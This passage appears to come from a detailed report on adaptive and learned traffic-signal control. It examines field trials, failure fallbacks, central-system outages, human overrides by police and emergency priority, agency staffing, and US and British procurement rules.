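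Torabi and colleagues ran DALI for 260 hours and the city's existing system, which has functions like those of SCATS, for another 260. Average delay at a junction was 16.7 seconds per vehicle with DALI, 40 percent less than the 27.9 seconds with the existing system. The comparison somewhat favours DALI, because 45 percent of its hours were at weekends, against 27 percent for the existing system. But delay was also 44 percent lower in weekday rush hours, and about 31 percent lower in DALI's weakest period, the quieter hours of weekdays, so the mix of days can't explain most of the gain. The evaluation was not independent, since DALI's developers wrote it with two city employees.

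The street exposed several faults that the simulations had missed:

| What went wrong | Effect | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers' clocks disagreed | Agents miscalculated when vehicles would arrive | All agents used one time server |
| A detector froze or switched at random | Agents received false counts | Agents substituted estimates based on past data |
| An agent lost its link to the controller | One phase kept getting its maximum green and the others their minimum | The controller took over after two minutes |
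| Heavy rain slowed the links and disrupted detectors | Agents' information was late or wrong | Agents handed back control when replies took over 300 milliseconds |
| Roadworks changed a junction's layout | The agent's model of the junction was out of date | Researchers redefined the junction |

Traffic at 30 mph covers 220 feet in five seconds. With a clock error of that size, a green timed for the front of a group of cars would come on after they had braked, or before they were near.

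The broken link is the clearest case of a fault that the safety layers can't catch, because the signals never break the rules those layers enforce. When the link dropped, the last virtual detector that the agent had marked as occupied stayed that way. Suppose it belonged to a side road with a 30-second maximum green, and the main road's minimum was 10 seconds. With 10 seconds lost to the changes, the main road would be green for a fifth of each cycle. A lane that drains at 1,800 vehicles an hour could then serve only 360. If 720 arrived each hour, the queue in each lane would grow by 6 cars a minute, to 12 extra cars after two minutes and 180 after half an hour.

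The timer that ends this has to run in the cabinet, since an agent can't hand back control over a link that is down.

After the DALI trial, Richardson began a year-long upgrade of its communications and detectors before extending the system to more junctions, even though DALI's main selling point was that it needed no new hardware.

### Seattle's communication, flash and detection faults

Seattle cut its adaptive signal trial near the University of Washington from 31 signals to six because of short breaks in communication. According to the city's final report to the Federal Highway Administration, the central platform was unreliable whenever minor, intermittent failures occurred. The city replaced it with software inside the signal controllers, which exchange data directly with their neighbours.

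SDOT concluded that fibre-optic cable is the best medium for networks that link traffic signals. Fibre makes dropped links less common. When a link does fail, a junction that runs its own control software loses only its neighbours' data and can still respond to the vehicles at its own stop lines.

The controller beside the light-rail station kept going into flash mode after SDOT added pedestrian counts from cameras. It was already handling the adaptive software, detailed performance logging and priority for emergency vehicles. SDOT had not diagnosed the fault when the grant ended in July 2025. If the combination of systems caused it, testing each one separately might never have revealed the problem.

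Flash was the safe response each time, but it served pedestrians poorly. The new system was designed to give them more walk signals, and US rules require pedestrian signals to be off during flash. In one count, about 260 people an hour used this crossing.

Cyclist detection failed less visibly. SDOT wanted to detect at least 90 percent of cyclists in all conditions. In spring 2024 the cameras detected 98 percent of 165 cyclists on a dry day and all 63 on a wet one. At night they missed the target, especially in rain, and SDOT suspected headlight glare on standing water. A newer processing unit let two cameras watch the same patch of road. That setup made 97 percent of 175 possible detections on a rainy morning in May 2025.

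SDOT counted this as meeting the target, but the test provides little evidence of how well the system detects cyclists in the dark. It ran from about 4 to 6 am as the sky grew lighter, and only four of the 175 possible detections came in the darkest part. A system that misses half of all cyclists would still detect four in a row one time in 16. The test probably also had fewer headlights than a wet winter evening, when a missed cyclist could be left waiting at a red light in heavy traffic.

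SDOT's staff could compare the output of the cyclist and pedestrian systems with what was happening on the street and see when it was wrong. They often couldn't tell whether the hardware, software, input or algorithm was to blame, so they had to rely on the suppliers. A much more ordinary fault affected one type of controller, which stored its logs on SD memory cards that are not designed for constant writing. Several cards failed, which interrupted systems and destroyed data.

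SDOT's software now sends automatic alerts, for example when more than 15 percent of cycles end with vehicles still waiting. Engineers previously learned of many such problems from complaints or at the next retiming. Some alerts compare a signal's performance with its average over the past 28 days. These should catch a sudden failure but may miss a detector that deteriorates slowly, because the average falls too. A separate monthly trend alert would help only if the decline were fast enough to cross its threshold.

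### Designing a fallback

Graceful degradation means that a system loses only the functions that depended on the broken part. At a traffic signal, the choice of fallback depends on what has failed. If the links to other junctions fail but the detectors still work, the junction can use actuated control, which relies on detectors but not on those links. If the detectors fail, it needs a fixed plan, and coordinating that plan with neighbouring junctions requires synchronised clocks. Flashing operation is for faults that leave no safe way to run the normal sequence.

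An FHWA guide (2012) lists failure and fallback among the matters an agency should settle before buying an adaptive system. The sample requirements in FHWA's *Model Systems Engineering Documents for Adaptive Signal Control Technology (ASCT) Systems* call for the system to switch automatically to other data or a simpler method, alert staff and keep a permanent log of the failure. They also require that the local controller still receive every detector signal if the adaptive processor stops. This requirement is important for designs such as Richardson's, in which virtual detectors take over from real ones.

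The samples leave blanks for the number of failed detectors that should trigger the fallback and the number of minutes before an alarm, and the right values are hard to choose. Richardson's two-minute limit works for a link that goes down and stays down. But if a link drops for 20 seconds in every minute, a timer that restarts with each reconnection never reaches two minutes, even though the software is missing a third of its data. Seattle's platform had trouble with similar intermittent failures. A better rule would also count the total time lost over, say, ten minutes, and wait for a stable link before returning to adaptive control.

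An actuated signal needs a rule for failed detectors, because drivers on a side road may wait indefinitely if the loop there never registers a car. In the Australian state of Victoria, a faulty detector or push button requests its phase automatically, according to Transport Victoria's *FAQs and further reading*. Drivers then get a green, but the signal may also give one to an empty road. With a 90-second cycle, 10 seconds of unneeded green and another 10 for the two changes would take about 13 minutes of every hour from the main road. The rule is worth the lost time only if someone repairs the detector soon, and Transport Victoria says it monitors faults automatically.

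Faulty detectors can be hard for a learned policy to handle because a loop that wrongly registers a car gives it the same input as a real car would, unless designers mark the reading as invalid. The remedies that Al Rafi and colleagues tested often made matters worse, which is a reason to prefer a simple check outside the policy, such as one that flags a loop if it stays occupied for ten minutes while vehicles cross the loops beside it. If the check finds a fault, the junction can switch to a control method that doesn't use that loop.

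### When the central system goes offline

In Park City, Utah, the fallback kept the traffic signals working but was badly suited to the traffic. Means reports in *Park City's 'Smart' Traffic Signals Became 'Dumb' Ones, Causing Traffic Jam* that the state transport department lost its connection to the city's adaptive signals one Tuesday, and the signals began giving every movement an equal share of green. By the evening rush, traffic on State Route 224 had backed up for several miles. The connection was not restored until about 8:30 pm.

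Alfred Knotts, the city's transport planning manager, said that at one junction, for example, the adaptive system would typically give a side movement about 10 seconds of green and the main movement up to 210. If those were the only two movements, equal shares would cut the main road's share of the green from 95 percent to 50, and the road could carry only about half as many vehicles. A stored plan for the evening rush would have avoided much of this without needing the lost connection.

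According to one expert, South Australia's signals coped better when Telstra's mobile network failed on 8 July 2026. Paul Gardner-Stephens of Flinders University, quoted in Scimex's *Major Telstra outage hits phones, public transport, traffic lights, and card payments*, praised them for falling back to a simpler sequence while some regional trains stopped altogether. He assumed the junctions carried less traffic than usual, but there are no measurements of how much less. The outage apparently began when parts of Telstra's network lost their shared time, a larger version of the clock problem in Richardson.

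GovTech Review's *Server outage disrupted Hobart traffic system* reports that an outage at a Tasmanian government data centre cut communication between SCATS and Hobart's traffic signals, so the state could not optimise their timing.

On 13 August 2019, traffic signals at 14 major junctions in Cebu City, in the Philippines, were out from 7 am to 2 pm, according to SunStar's *Traffic lights in Cebu City to be upgraded* (2019). The signals ran on a 30-year-old SCATS system. The city blamed a circuit board that synchronised the lights, and sent traffic enforcers to direct vehicles by hand. This was a failure of old hardware, and there is no sign that SCATS's adaptive calculations caused it, but one shared part should not be able to darken 14 junctions. The mayor chose to adopt the system that two neighbouring cities had bought, which SunStar describes as fixed-time control.

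Cities without adaptive control can also depend on a central computer. CBS News' *Computer Glitch Affecting Flow Of Mpls. Traffic Lights* reports that a power cut affected the computer that coordinates about 700 signals in Minneapolis, and that the city expected repairs to take several days. The City of Calgary says it cannot coordinate its signals if they lose contact with the central system. A failure matters more under adaptive control when the central computer also decides how long each green lasts, as it apparently did in Park City.

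More links also mean more ways in for an attacker, and researchers have shown that outsiders can remotely alter poorly secured signals.

### Chattanooga's supervised test

Two US national laboratories tested new model predictive control software on real traffic signals at four junctions on Shallowford Road in Chattanooga, Tennessee. The tests ran from 11:30 am to 1:30 pm on four days in June 2021, with people watching throughout (Wang, Severino and colleagues, 2022, *Deploying a Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control Algorithm*). Model predictive control uses a traffic model to forecast the effect of different timings, applies the best one and repeats the process with fresh measurements. It is an engineered method with no trained policy.

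The team limited the damage a fault could do. The software changed only the splits in the existing plan, and a separate program checked that each new timing was valid before sending it to the controllers. The team averaged sensor readings over five minutes and waited four minutes between updates, so a single bad reading had little influence. Researchers and city engineers watched the controllers' status and live video, including a view of a motorway exit where a long queue would have been dangerous. They recorded the old timing before each session and restored it afterwards.

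The cameras had a poor view of distant queues, so the researchers used each junction's camera to look towards the next junction. They marked several detection areas in each lane and kept those whose readings clearly distinguished light traffic from congestion. Where no area worked well enough, they entered a constant based on past traffic. This kept the software running, but it would not have detected an unusual queue on one of those approaches.

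Between noon and 1 pm, delay was 8 to 30 percent lower than on the same weekdays a week earlier, and 17 to 32 percent lower than a week later. A second set of vehicle-tracking data showed a 45 percent reduction over the four days. Both data sets show that delay fell, but by different amounts, and the software ran for only eight hours in total.

Wang and colleagues concluded that the algorithm needed more work before it could run around the clock. The test's safeguards also depended on staff who would not normally be available. A city can assign several people to four junctions at lunchtime, but it can't do that for hundreds of signals all night, so automatic checks and fallbacks have to replace the staff.

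The laboratories also built a digital twin, a simulation of the real junctions, their signal timing and their sensors. In NREL's *Digital twin project green lights traffic congestion improvements*, project co-leader Wesley Jones says that testing in the twin avoids disruption on the street. Engineers could use a twin to simulate failed detectors and broken links, although Richardson's experience suggests that it would cover only the faults they thought to include.

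### Have these failures caused crashes?

The public accounts of these deployments document no crash caused by adaptive or learned signal software. Knotts knew of no such crash during the Park City jam, though he pointed out that the queues made it harder for emergency vehicles to get through.

A storm in early 2023 cut power to traffic signals in Austin, Texas. Austin Monitor's *Dark traffic signals lead to havoc, hazards across Austin* (2023) reports that 118 signals were completely dark at the peak. About half of the city's signals had batteries, but these lasted six hours at most. Drivers are supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, yet people reported near misses and collisions, especially at night. Adaptive software played no part, but the outage shows how dangerous a junction can become when its signals cannot even flash.

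The absence of documented crashes is only weak evidence that the software is safe. Learned controllers have run at very few junctions, and a crash report may not show that bad timing contributed. If a detector misses a waiting driver who eventually gives up and goes through the red light, the police will probably record only that the driver ran a red light. To find the cause, an investigator would need the controller's log for the minutes before the crash, but a failed memory card can destroy that log.

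## Who can overrule the controller, and when do they?

Police officers, emergency vehicles, buses, control-room staff and traffic engineers can all overrule an adaptive signal. Few publications report how often they do so, and fewer measure the effect on traffic. Nearly all the evidence concerns controllers with engineered rules. For learned controllers, the accounts from Manchester describe how the supplier monitored the learned policy, but not how often anyone intervened.

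An override is any action by which a person or a priority system replaces the controller's decision, unlike the automatic fallback that follows a fault. The main forms, from fastest to slowest, are:

| Override | Takes effect in | Who has the authority | Usual trigger | How control returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police officer changes the lights by hand | Seconds | Traffic police | Heavy traffic, a crash, an official convoy | The officer switches back to automatic |
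| Priority for an emergency vehicle or bus | Seconds | The agency that decides which vehicles qualify | The vehicle's position or a dispatch message | Automatically, once the vehicle has passed |
| Control-room intervention | Minutes | Operators with the right account | An alert, a camera view, a phone call | The operator cancels it |
| New limits or weights | Days to months | City engineers, or the supplier of a learned policy | Complaints, poor results | The change stays until someone reverses it |
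| Switching adaptive control off | Often months | The agency that owns the signals | Repeated faults, no benefit, lack of staff | Only if the agency decides to restart it |

Returning control to the software needs care, because the lights may be partway through a sequence it didn't select. A draft standard from the Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) defines an all-red state for such abrupt changes. It covers the return to automatic control from manual control and from a "hurry call" (a priority request).

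### Police at the junction

Bengaluru, in southern India, publishes figures on manual control of its signals. Its adaptive system covers 169 junctions, and the traffic police run it day to day, according to Indian Infrastructure's *Smart Mobility* (2026), an article by the company that integrated the system. Cameras detect vehicles, and an algorithm adjusts the cycle, splits and offsets. The city calls this AI, but the published descriptions don't show that the timing rule was learned through training. Each junction can run in a coordinated mode, in a vehicle-actuated mode that responds only to local traffic, or in a manual mode in which an officer takes over.

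Deccan Herald's *AI traffic system cuts travel time by a third at key junctions* reports that in October 2024, when the system had reached 60 junctions, police used manual mode 5 percent of the time, mainly for VIPs and ambulances. The signals ran automatically 90 percent of the time, which leaves 5 percent unexplained. In December 2025 the city's police commissioner, Singh, said in *How Bengaluru rewired its traffic signals to beat gridlock* that manual overrides across all 169 junctions were less than 5 percent, even in peak hours.

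Singh did not say what the 5 percent is a share of. If it is a share of time, it could still amount to 200 hours of manual control a day across the city. The figure also comes from the force whose officers do the overriding, and it is hard to reconcile with what Singh had said earlier that year. "Manual intervention is key," he said in Deccan Herald's *Tech city decides to bank on personnel to trim traffic woes*, adding that it worked best where thousands of people enter the city each morning. He had told senior officers as well as constables to staff junctions at peak times. Both statements could be true, because an officer can clear a crashed car or stop drivers from blocking a junction without touching the signals.

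Whether officers time the lights better than the software probably depends on how far the queues reach. If an officer gives each of two roads four minutes of green, and the light changes take 10 seconds per cycle, the junction loses 2 percent of its time, compared with 11 percent in a 90-second cycle. That is about 10 percent more green, which helps if both roads have long queues. But during the four-minute red, a side-road lane receiving 480 cars an hour would build up a queue of 32 cars, about 224 metres long. In a street grid like Pittsburgh's East Liberty, that queue would block the previous junction after about two minutes, and the officer might not see the blockage.

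The officer can also see things that detectors miss, such as a stalled lorry or a crowd spilling off the pavement. Bengaluru's police have plenty of practice at directing traffic. In September 2024 they were doing it at about 900 junctions without signals, according to Deccan Herald's *Smart signals AI takes over 41 junctions in Bengaluru*. But Verma, an expert quoted in Deccan Herald's *Smart junctions adopt adaptive signals*, thought that police changes to the city's older preset timings had only added to the inefficiency. Neither Verma's criticism nor Singh's praise is backed by a measurement of the same junction under both kinds of control.

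Hand control may also have made some junctions more dangerous. In 2025 drivers complained that adaptive signals in several parts of Bengaluru were going straight from green to red, and one motorcyclist had received two fines. At 30 mph, with the reaction time and braking rate used earlier, a car needs about 140 feet to stop, so a driver closer than that to the signal has no safe option without a yellow light. A former police commissioner, Bhaskar Rao, blamed officers who kept switching the lights by hand to clear traffic. But Deccan Herald's *City's AI traffic signals cut out amber, push riders into red alert* reports that some commuters saw the same thing in vehicle-actuated mode, which would suggest a faulty setting or controller. A senior traffic official admitted there was a problem at some junctions, while the head of the traffic police said nobody had told him about it.

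Other Indian police forces hold similar powers. The Hitavada's *Red or Green?* reported that Nagpur had smart signals working at 52 junctions by June 2026, but that some were blinking yellow because the traffic police required it. In November 2026, the Hindi newspaper Jagran reported that officers in Mohali were due to get a phone app that changes the lights at four junctions for VIP movements and emergencies. An app could make overrides more frequent, since officers would no longer have to stand at the cabinet, but it could also record who made each one.

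In Pune, the dispute was about who should be in charge. The Bridge Chronicle's *PMC Under Fire for Mismanaged ₹102-Crore Traffic Signal System* reports that the police refused in 2024 to take over a new system at 124 junctions. Its timings were fixed and had been set without studying traffic flow, and the police wanted speed surveys and evidence of what timing changes would do. Control had been split between the city, its Smart City company and the police. The Bridge Chronicle's *Advanced Traffic Management System Transferred to Pune Police for Better Management* reports that it passed to the police after six months of talks. Neither article covers how often officers work the signals by hand.

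### Priority for emergency vehicles and buses

Engineers distinguish preemption, which interrupts the normal sequence for a fire engine or a train, from priority, which usually lengthens a bus's green light or starts it earlier. In the same national survey that counted adaptive systems, the U.S. Department of Transportation found that 91 percent of state highway districts with signals use at least one of the two, as do 62 percent of local agencies. The most common uses are for emergency vehicles and near railway crossings.

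Seattle tested emergency preemption at 23 signals near the University of Washington. Green Wave, the system it tested, uses data from the emergency dispatch centre to turn signals green ahead of an emergency vehicle, so that the traffic in front of it can clear. According to the city's final report to FHWA, the share of emergency vehicles that arrived on green rose from 59 percent in August 2023 to 76 percent in the year starting May 2024, and their average speed rose from 17.3 to 25 mph.

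The gain in arrivals on green may be smaller than that. When the city compared August 2023 with August 2024, the share rose only to 67 percent, half the improvement. Traffic beside a university is different in August, so comparing the same month in both years is probably fairer, although it uses only one month from each year. The city had no speed figures for August 2024. It also claims in its summary that response times improved by more than 40 percent, but a 45 percent rise in speed shortens a journey by 31 percent. Over a mile, that saves about a minute, which can still matter a great deal to a patient in cardiac arrest.

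The disruption to everyone else is unknown. Seattle had expected delay on side streets to increase, and had planned to check that the disruption lasted no more than 15 minutes. It could measure neither, because some controllers were faulty, staff had set up some junctions wrongly in the monitoring software, and communication sometimes failed. The city calls the results a strong case for citywide expansion, and is already using the same technology to give buses priority.

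A calculation shows what the missing data might have contained. Suppose a side-road lane gets 30 seconds of green in a 90-second cycle, enough for 15 cars, and 12 arrive each cycle. If a fire engine on the main road makes the lane miss one green, 12 cars are left over. The lane can clear only three extra cars per cycle, so it takes four cycles, or 6 minutes, to recover. With 14 arrivals per cycle, it takes 21 minutes. At the lower demand, the lane has room for 120 extra cars an hour, and each missed green removes room for 15. Eight calls an hour would use up all the spare room, and at that rate or higher the queue would never clear.

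Frequent priority calls also undo the optimiser's timing adjustments. A system such as SCOOT changes its timing a few seconds at a time, so it can still be returning to its offsets when the next call arrives. It may also treat the side-road queue left by a fire engine as a rise in demand and give that road more green time just as the queue is clearing. Surtrac would have to discard its schedule and make a new one, which it can do quickly. A learned policy can also react at once, but it may handle the resulting queues badly if its training didn't include simulated priority calls. Seattle's trial can't settle this because its new adaptive software started only in February 2025, near the end of the measurements.

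Buses request priority far more often than fire engines do, so the trade-off is sharper. In Highways News, VivaCity, which sells a competing product, called SCOOT's bus priority "a relatively blunt instrument" that helps late buses at the expense of the whole system. But bus priority may improve the system's overall performance if one counts people instead of vehicles.

Someone also has to decide which vehicles get priority. Bengaluru's system tracks emergency vehicles by GPS and changes the signals along preset routes. Singh listed "VVIP movements" among the next uses. A minister's car would then delay side-street traffic as an ambulance does, and drivers waiting at the red light could not tell which had caused it.

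### What operators see

Control room staff can intervene only in problems they notice. The owner of SCATS describes an interface in which operators watch signals live, change settings, handle incidents and open a green corridor along a route. The interface also supports view-only accounts. One user can monitor up to ten junctions at once, while a regional computer can run 250. Watching all of them would take 25 people, so operators depend on alerts.

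In Manchester, VivaCity's staff at first received the alerts from its learned controller and tuned the thresholds. That was reasonable for a prototype, but it let the developer decide what counted as trouble. The company planned to give later customers a dashboard showing the controller's state, the algorithm's actions and the demand for each phase, along with congestion alerts that they could check on the cameras. An engineer using the dashboard could see that the policy had left a side road waiting for three minutes, but would have to guess why.

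Seattle's signal monitoring software combines several measures into a health score out of 100, and engineers weight each measure from 1 to 5. Suppose a score had two measures, with main-road arrivals on green weighted 5 and side-road queues weighted 1. A 30-point drop in the side-road measure would lower the score by only 5 points, perhaps too little to trigger an alert. Staff thought the system could replace some site visits, which would save hours of work. But an engineer at the kerb can notice a pedestrian who gives up waiting, which the software may not record.

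### Changing limits and weights

Sometimes the right response to a bad decision is to change the rule behind it, as Seattle's engineers did when they lengthened walk times on Mercer Street. A city engineer can usually change an engineered rule by editing a setting. A new maximum green can take effect just as quickly with a learned policy, because the controller in the cabinet enforces it, but the policy will then be operating under limits it wasn't trained with.

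Changing the reward takes longer. If a council decides that pedestrians' waits should count twice as much, the supplier normally has to train and test a new policy. Training need not take long (the Lemgo policy took about 90 minutes on a computer cluster), so most of the delay would come from testing and approval. One design for bus priority, so far tested only in simulation, avoids retraining by letting operators adjust the reward weights while the policy runs. Without a feature like this, the city's engineers can no longer change priorities themselves and have to rely on the supplier.

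### Agencies that gave up on adaptive control

The most useful count of abandoned systems is old. *Adaptive Traffic Control Systems*, which the National Academies published in 2010, surveyed 45 agencies, 34 of them in North America. Of the 44 that had tried adaptive control, 38 were still running it, one had removed it after a trial, and five had shut it down:

- One had a poor detector layout and other operational problems.
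- One faced budget cuts, staff reassignments and roadworks that destroyed many of its detectors, all at the same time.
- One had operational problems and returned most of its signals to coordinated actuated control.
- One could not make the system work with the signals that meter traffic onto a motorway.
- One found no benefit and had trouble with both hardware and software.

Detectors were a factor in two cases and staffing in one. None of the five agencies named distrust, though "operational problems" could reflect a lack of confidence. Agencies that had shut down their systems may also have been less willing to reply. Eight of the 42 North American agencies approached did not reply, and if all eight had shut down their systems, the share of agencies that had done so would rise from 11 percent to 25 percent. The survey predates every street trial of a learned controller, and it doesn't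 show which of the five agencies were American.

Later cases fit the same pattern. Illinois switched off Champaign's system partly because it was unsure about maintenance, and Seattle dropped its central platform because of unreliable links. Bengaluru shelved wider use of a second, Japanese-designed system called MODERATO after an unsatisfactory trial in 2024. Singh blamed glitches and promised the signals would return.

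Some agencies in the survey that kept their systems were also uneasy about them. The National Academies report that some users, when asked about unpleasant surprises, complained of a "black box" whose operation was hard to explain. These systems used engineered rules, so staff cannot always follow rules that an engineer could in principle read. About 73 percent of users would install the same system again, including roughly 90 percent of those with at least 50 adaptive junctions but only 47 percent of the rest.

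Staffing probably explains some of that gap. The researchers fitted a curve to the survey answers, and it implies about 4 signal-timing staff for an agency with 100 signals and about 20 for one with 1,000. The larger agency has fewer people per signal, but it can let one or two of them specialise in the adaptive system. The smaller agency may lose most of its expertise if one person resigns.

### Losing the skill to overrule

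Many agencies buy adaptive control to avoid retiming signals, but it changes their work more than it reduces it. The National Academies found that adaptive systems need more engineering skill than conventional ones, that agencies often don't recognise this when they buy, and that staff rarely get the chance to learn to operate them fully. According to a handbook cited in the Federal Highway Administration's *Arterial Management Program*, agencies have also wrongly expected upgraded signals to need less maintenance, and so have budgeted for too few staff with too little skill.

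In the 2010 survey, 31 percent of users said they knew their system very well and 38 percent said they had a good working knowledge. The other 31 percent did not consider themselves specialists or had only a limited understanding. These are self-ratings taken at one time, so they can't show whether skill declined after the software took over. A decline is plausible, since an engineer who hasn't timed a corridor for five years will find it harder to judge whether the software is doing badly and to write a plan to replace it.

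A city could guard against this cheaply by having its engineers retime a few junctions every year and run the new plan there for a week. This is practical, since Seattle and Omaha both went back to their old timing for a week to evaluate their software. It would keep the backup plan current and provide a fresh comparison with the software, though drivers may have a slower week if the software is better.

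### What an override log should hold

SCATS keeps an audit trail of changes to data, changes of plan and manual interventions. That is a good start, but a list of interventions doesn't show whether they helped. A fuller log would record, for each override:

- the junction, the start and end times, and the mode before and after
- the person or vehicle responsible, under an individual login where a person acted
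- the reason, chosen from a short list such as crash, ambulance, convoy, event or congestion
- every change of the lights, including yellow and red clearance
- queues and waiting times on each approach, and at the crossings, from a few minutes before the override until traffic recovers
- for a learned controller, the action the policy would have taken

A record of every light change would have helped settle the argument over Bengaluru's missing yellow lights. Engineers could have checked whether the junctions were in manual mode each time the yellow was missing, and the motorcyclist could have used the record to contest the fines. Officers' reasons for taking over also matter, because they determine what needs to be fixed. If officers take over one junction every evening because of congestion, the software probably has the wrong limits or objective there, whereas takeovers made only for ambulances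 require no change.

Even a complete log would not prove that an override was better than the software. Officers tend to step in when traffic is already bad, so hours under manual control will look worse than automatic hours even if the officers help. Logging what the policy would have chosen during an override doesn't solve this, because nobody knows how traffic would have responded. A fairer test would randomly assign matched weekday peaks to police or automatic control, and let officers intervene in an emergency on any day. With 169 junctions and officers already working the peaks, Bengaluru could run this test without buying anything new.

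## What do procurement rules require, and what do they miss?

American and British rules on buying traffic signals mostly cover how a city plans the purchase and whether the equipment is safe. They cover much less of what happens after the city accepts the system, when a supplier may retrain a learned controller or stop supporting it. Most of the evidence comes from purchases of adaptive systems that follow rules written by engineers. Of the cities compared here, only Cambridge set out to buy a learned controller.

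A city usually buys adaptive control in parts. Detectors, signal controllers, data links, software and maintenance can come from different suppliers under separate contracts. For each contract, engineers specify what the city needs, invite offers, choose a supplier and test what arrives. In a low-bid purchase, the city takes the cheapest offer that meets the specification. With a request for proposals, it can also score quality and running costs.

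FHWA strongly recommends against low-bid purchasing for adaptive signals, mainly because they need too much integration and customisation for a city to buy them off the shelf. The lowest bid can also cost more over time. If one supplier charges $500,000 plus $90,000 a year for support, and another charges $700,000 plus $40,000 a year, the first system has the lower purchase price but costs $1.4 million over ten years, compared with $1.1 million for the second.

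### The federal systems engineering rule

The main US rule is Part 940 of Title 23 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which dates from 2001. FHWA's *ITS Architecture Implementation Program* gives the text. The rule covers electronics, communications or information processing that makes road transport safer or more efficient, if any of the money comes from the highway trust fund, the main federal account for roads. Before the government authorises that money for construction, the agency has to show that it has based the project on a systems engineering analysis. The analysis must include at least:

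- the parts of the regional plan for connecting transport systems that the project will carry out
- the roles of the agencies involved
- the requirements
- alternative designs and technologies that could meet them
- the options for buying the system
- the relevant standards and testing procedures
- the procedures and resources needed to run the system

The rule was still in use in 2026. MnDOT's *Intelligent Transportation Systems (ITS) Systems Engineering (SE)* applies it to every ITS project in Minnesota that uses trust fund money, and extends the same process to state-funded projects that connect to other systems.

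The rule does not cover a project with no trust fund money unless a state extends it, as Minnesota has. Private donors paid for most of Surtrac's pilot in Pittsburgh, and a city that relied entirely on such gifts would not need the analysis. The federal government can also exempt projects that serve certain national research objectives, and a trial of a learned controller might qualify.

The size of the analysis should match the scope of the project. This reduces paperwork for a town that is replacing a few detectors, but a small project can still use an unfamiliar method. A short analysis might satisfy the rule for a learned controller at one junction, even if nobody in the agency has run such a system before.

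### Needs, requirements and tests

FHWA published model documents for adaptive signals in 2012 to help agencies comply. They are templates with sample wording, and FHWA states that they are not a standard, specification or regulation. FHWA estimates that an experienced signal engineer can make a first pass through the needs and requirements in one or two days, though collecting the supporting data may take much longer.

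An agency starts with a concept of operations, which describes in plain language what drivers, pedestrians, bus operators and signal staff need. Engineers turn each need into requirements that a supplier can meet in any way it likes. They then write a verification plan to test whether the system meets the requirements, and a validation plan to measure whether it achieves the city's objectives. A system can pass verification but fail validation, for example if it makes every timing change correctly but average delay goes up.

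The templates also separate requirements from constraints. A city that insists on keeping its existing signal controllers, for example, sets a constraint that may rule out useful functions. Richardson set a similar constraint by barring new equipment, so its researchers had to work with the few detectors already there.

FHWA advises agencies to make each requirement verifiable and independent of any one vendor. This is hard for some of the needs in its templates, such as "distribute phase times in an equitable fashion". Under the sample requirements linked to that need, the system must keep each phase between the minimum and maximum lengths that the user sets. A system that gave the main road its maximum green and the side road its minimum in every cycle would meet these requirements, however long the side-road queue grew.

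Another sample addresses the problem more directly by requiring the system to detect phases that repeatedly leave vehicles waiting and to change its operation to minimise them. But "minimise" sets no specific limit for the system to meet. A city would do better to specify, say, that no more than 5 percent of side-road greens in any hour may end with vehicles still waiting, and to set a similar limit on pedestrians' waits. It would also need to state the traffic volumes at which the vehicle limit applies, because no timing can clear every queue at an overloaded junction.

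Illinois followed FHWA's procedure when it bought an adaptive system to evaluate, and Benekohal and colleagues describe how the project team prepared the requirements, selection criteria and bid document. FHWA's templates have headings for maintenance and equipment failure, but doubts about both still helped persuade the state to switch the system off. Written requirements can make an agency consider such questions, but they don't give its staff the experience to feel sure of the answers.

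FHWA's *Model Systems Engineering Documents for Central Traffic Signal Systems* now incorporates the 2012 templates. It reports more than 100 adaptive installations in the United States since 2010, many of which used the process. This count does not show whether systems bought this way work better or last longer than others.

FHWA intends the templates for choosing among existing products, and recommends a more detailed, customised process when an agency needs new software. A city that joins a trial while the supplier is still developing the learned controller therefore needs more engineering work than the templates provide, but may have only a pilot's budget.

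### Patented products and American parts

For about a century, federal rules restricted the use of patented or proprietary products in federally funded road projects, which affected adaptive signals because many are proprietary. FHWA's *Proprietary Products Final Rule Questions and Answers* (2019) explains that the agency removed the restrictions, effective 28 October 2019, to encourage innovation. To use such products, states no longer have to certify their choice, show that it is in the public interest or write an experimental work plan, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *FHWA Repeals 103-Year-Old Regulation That Banned Patented Materials in Construction*.

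The repeal makes it easier for a city to buy an unusual product with only one maker. Part 940 still requires the agency to analyse alternatives, so the agency can't begin by choosing a brand. But the repeal also removed a possible safeguard for new methods, the experimental work plan, which could have made an agency decide in advance what a trial of a learned controller would measure. Now that happens only if the agency or the funder asks for it.

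FHWA has loosened its rules on proprietary products but tightened those on where products come from. In January 2025, it ended a waiver that had exempted most manufactured goods, including signal electronics, since 1983. Final assembly must now take place in the United States for projects whose federal funds are committed on or after 1 October 2025. A year later, American parts were also due to make up more than 55 percent of the cost of each product's components. WTBA's *Upcoming webinars to detail manufactured products general waiver changes* (2026) still gave October 2026 as the start date for this requirement.

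FHWA counts a steel cabinet towards the 55 percent American-content threshold. If an equipped cabinet contains $10,000 of components, and $4,000 of that is an American steel cabinet, then more than $1,500 of the remaining $6,000 must also be American. State transport departments asked for a delay to the rule, and AASHTO Journal's *AASHTO Seeks ‘Build America, Buy America’ Rule Delay* lists signals, cameras, controllers and cabinets among the products that are hard to find with enough American content. The rule could therefore limit which sensors a learned controller can use, but it does not address how well the software serves people at the junction.

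### From type approval to a voluntary register in Britain

Until 2016, signal equipment in Britain needed type approval, a government certification that the product met the national specification. The Department for Transport ended type approval because it had not kept up with the industry. The Department moved some safety-critical requirements into the regulations, including the length of the amber light and the safety classes for controllers.

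A voluntary register called TOPAS replaced the rest. *TOPAS and the removal of a barrier to innovation explained*, by the register's administrator, Franklin, describes the process. A manufacturer submits a file showing that its product meets the specification, an independent body checks the file, and TOPAS lists the product. Anyone can propose a new standard free of charge by giving a use case and objective reasons for it. Experts from suppliers and road authorities then draft it, and a public consultation usually lasts three months. Franklin argues that this is faster than changing the law or a European standard. National Highways, which runs England's motorways and major roads, has its own product acceptance procedure and may ask for more evidence.

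Although the register is voluntary, a council can make its specifications binding through a contract. West Sussex County Council's *Signal installation standards* requires a safety audit of every design, including the completed controller specification form, which the auditing engineer must sign and date. An undated specification from Derby City Council requires "fully type approved" controllers. If the council still uses it, suppliers would have to prove they hold an approval the government no longer gives.

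These checks suit a product that stays the same. An engineer can audit the minimum greens and clearance times in a controller, and those limits will apply to any policy connected to it. But a signature on the controller form is not evidence that the policy allocates the remaining green time well, and it could not cover a policy the supplier trained a year later. TOPAS has begun a review of its controller standard and is considering pedestrian facilities and the needs of connected and automated vehicles, according to Highways News' *Major review of TOPAS2500 UK traffic signal controller standard initiated*. The review could also consider learned control.

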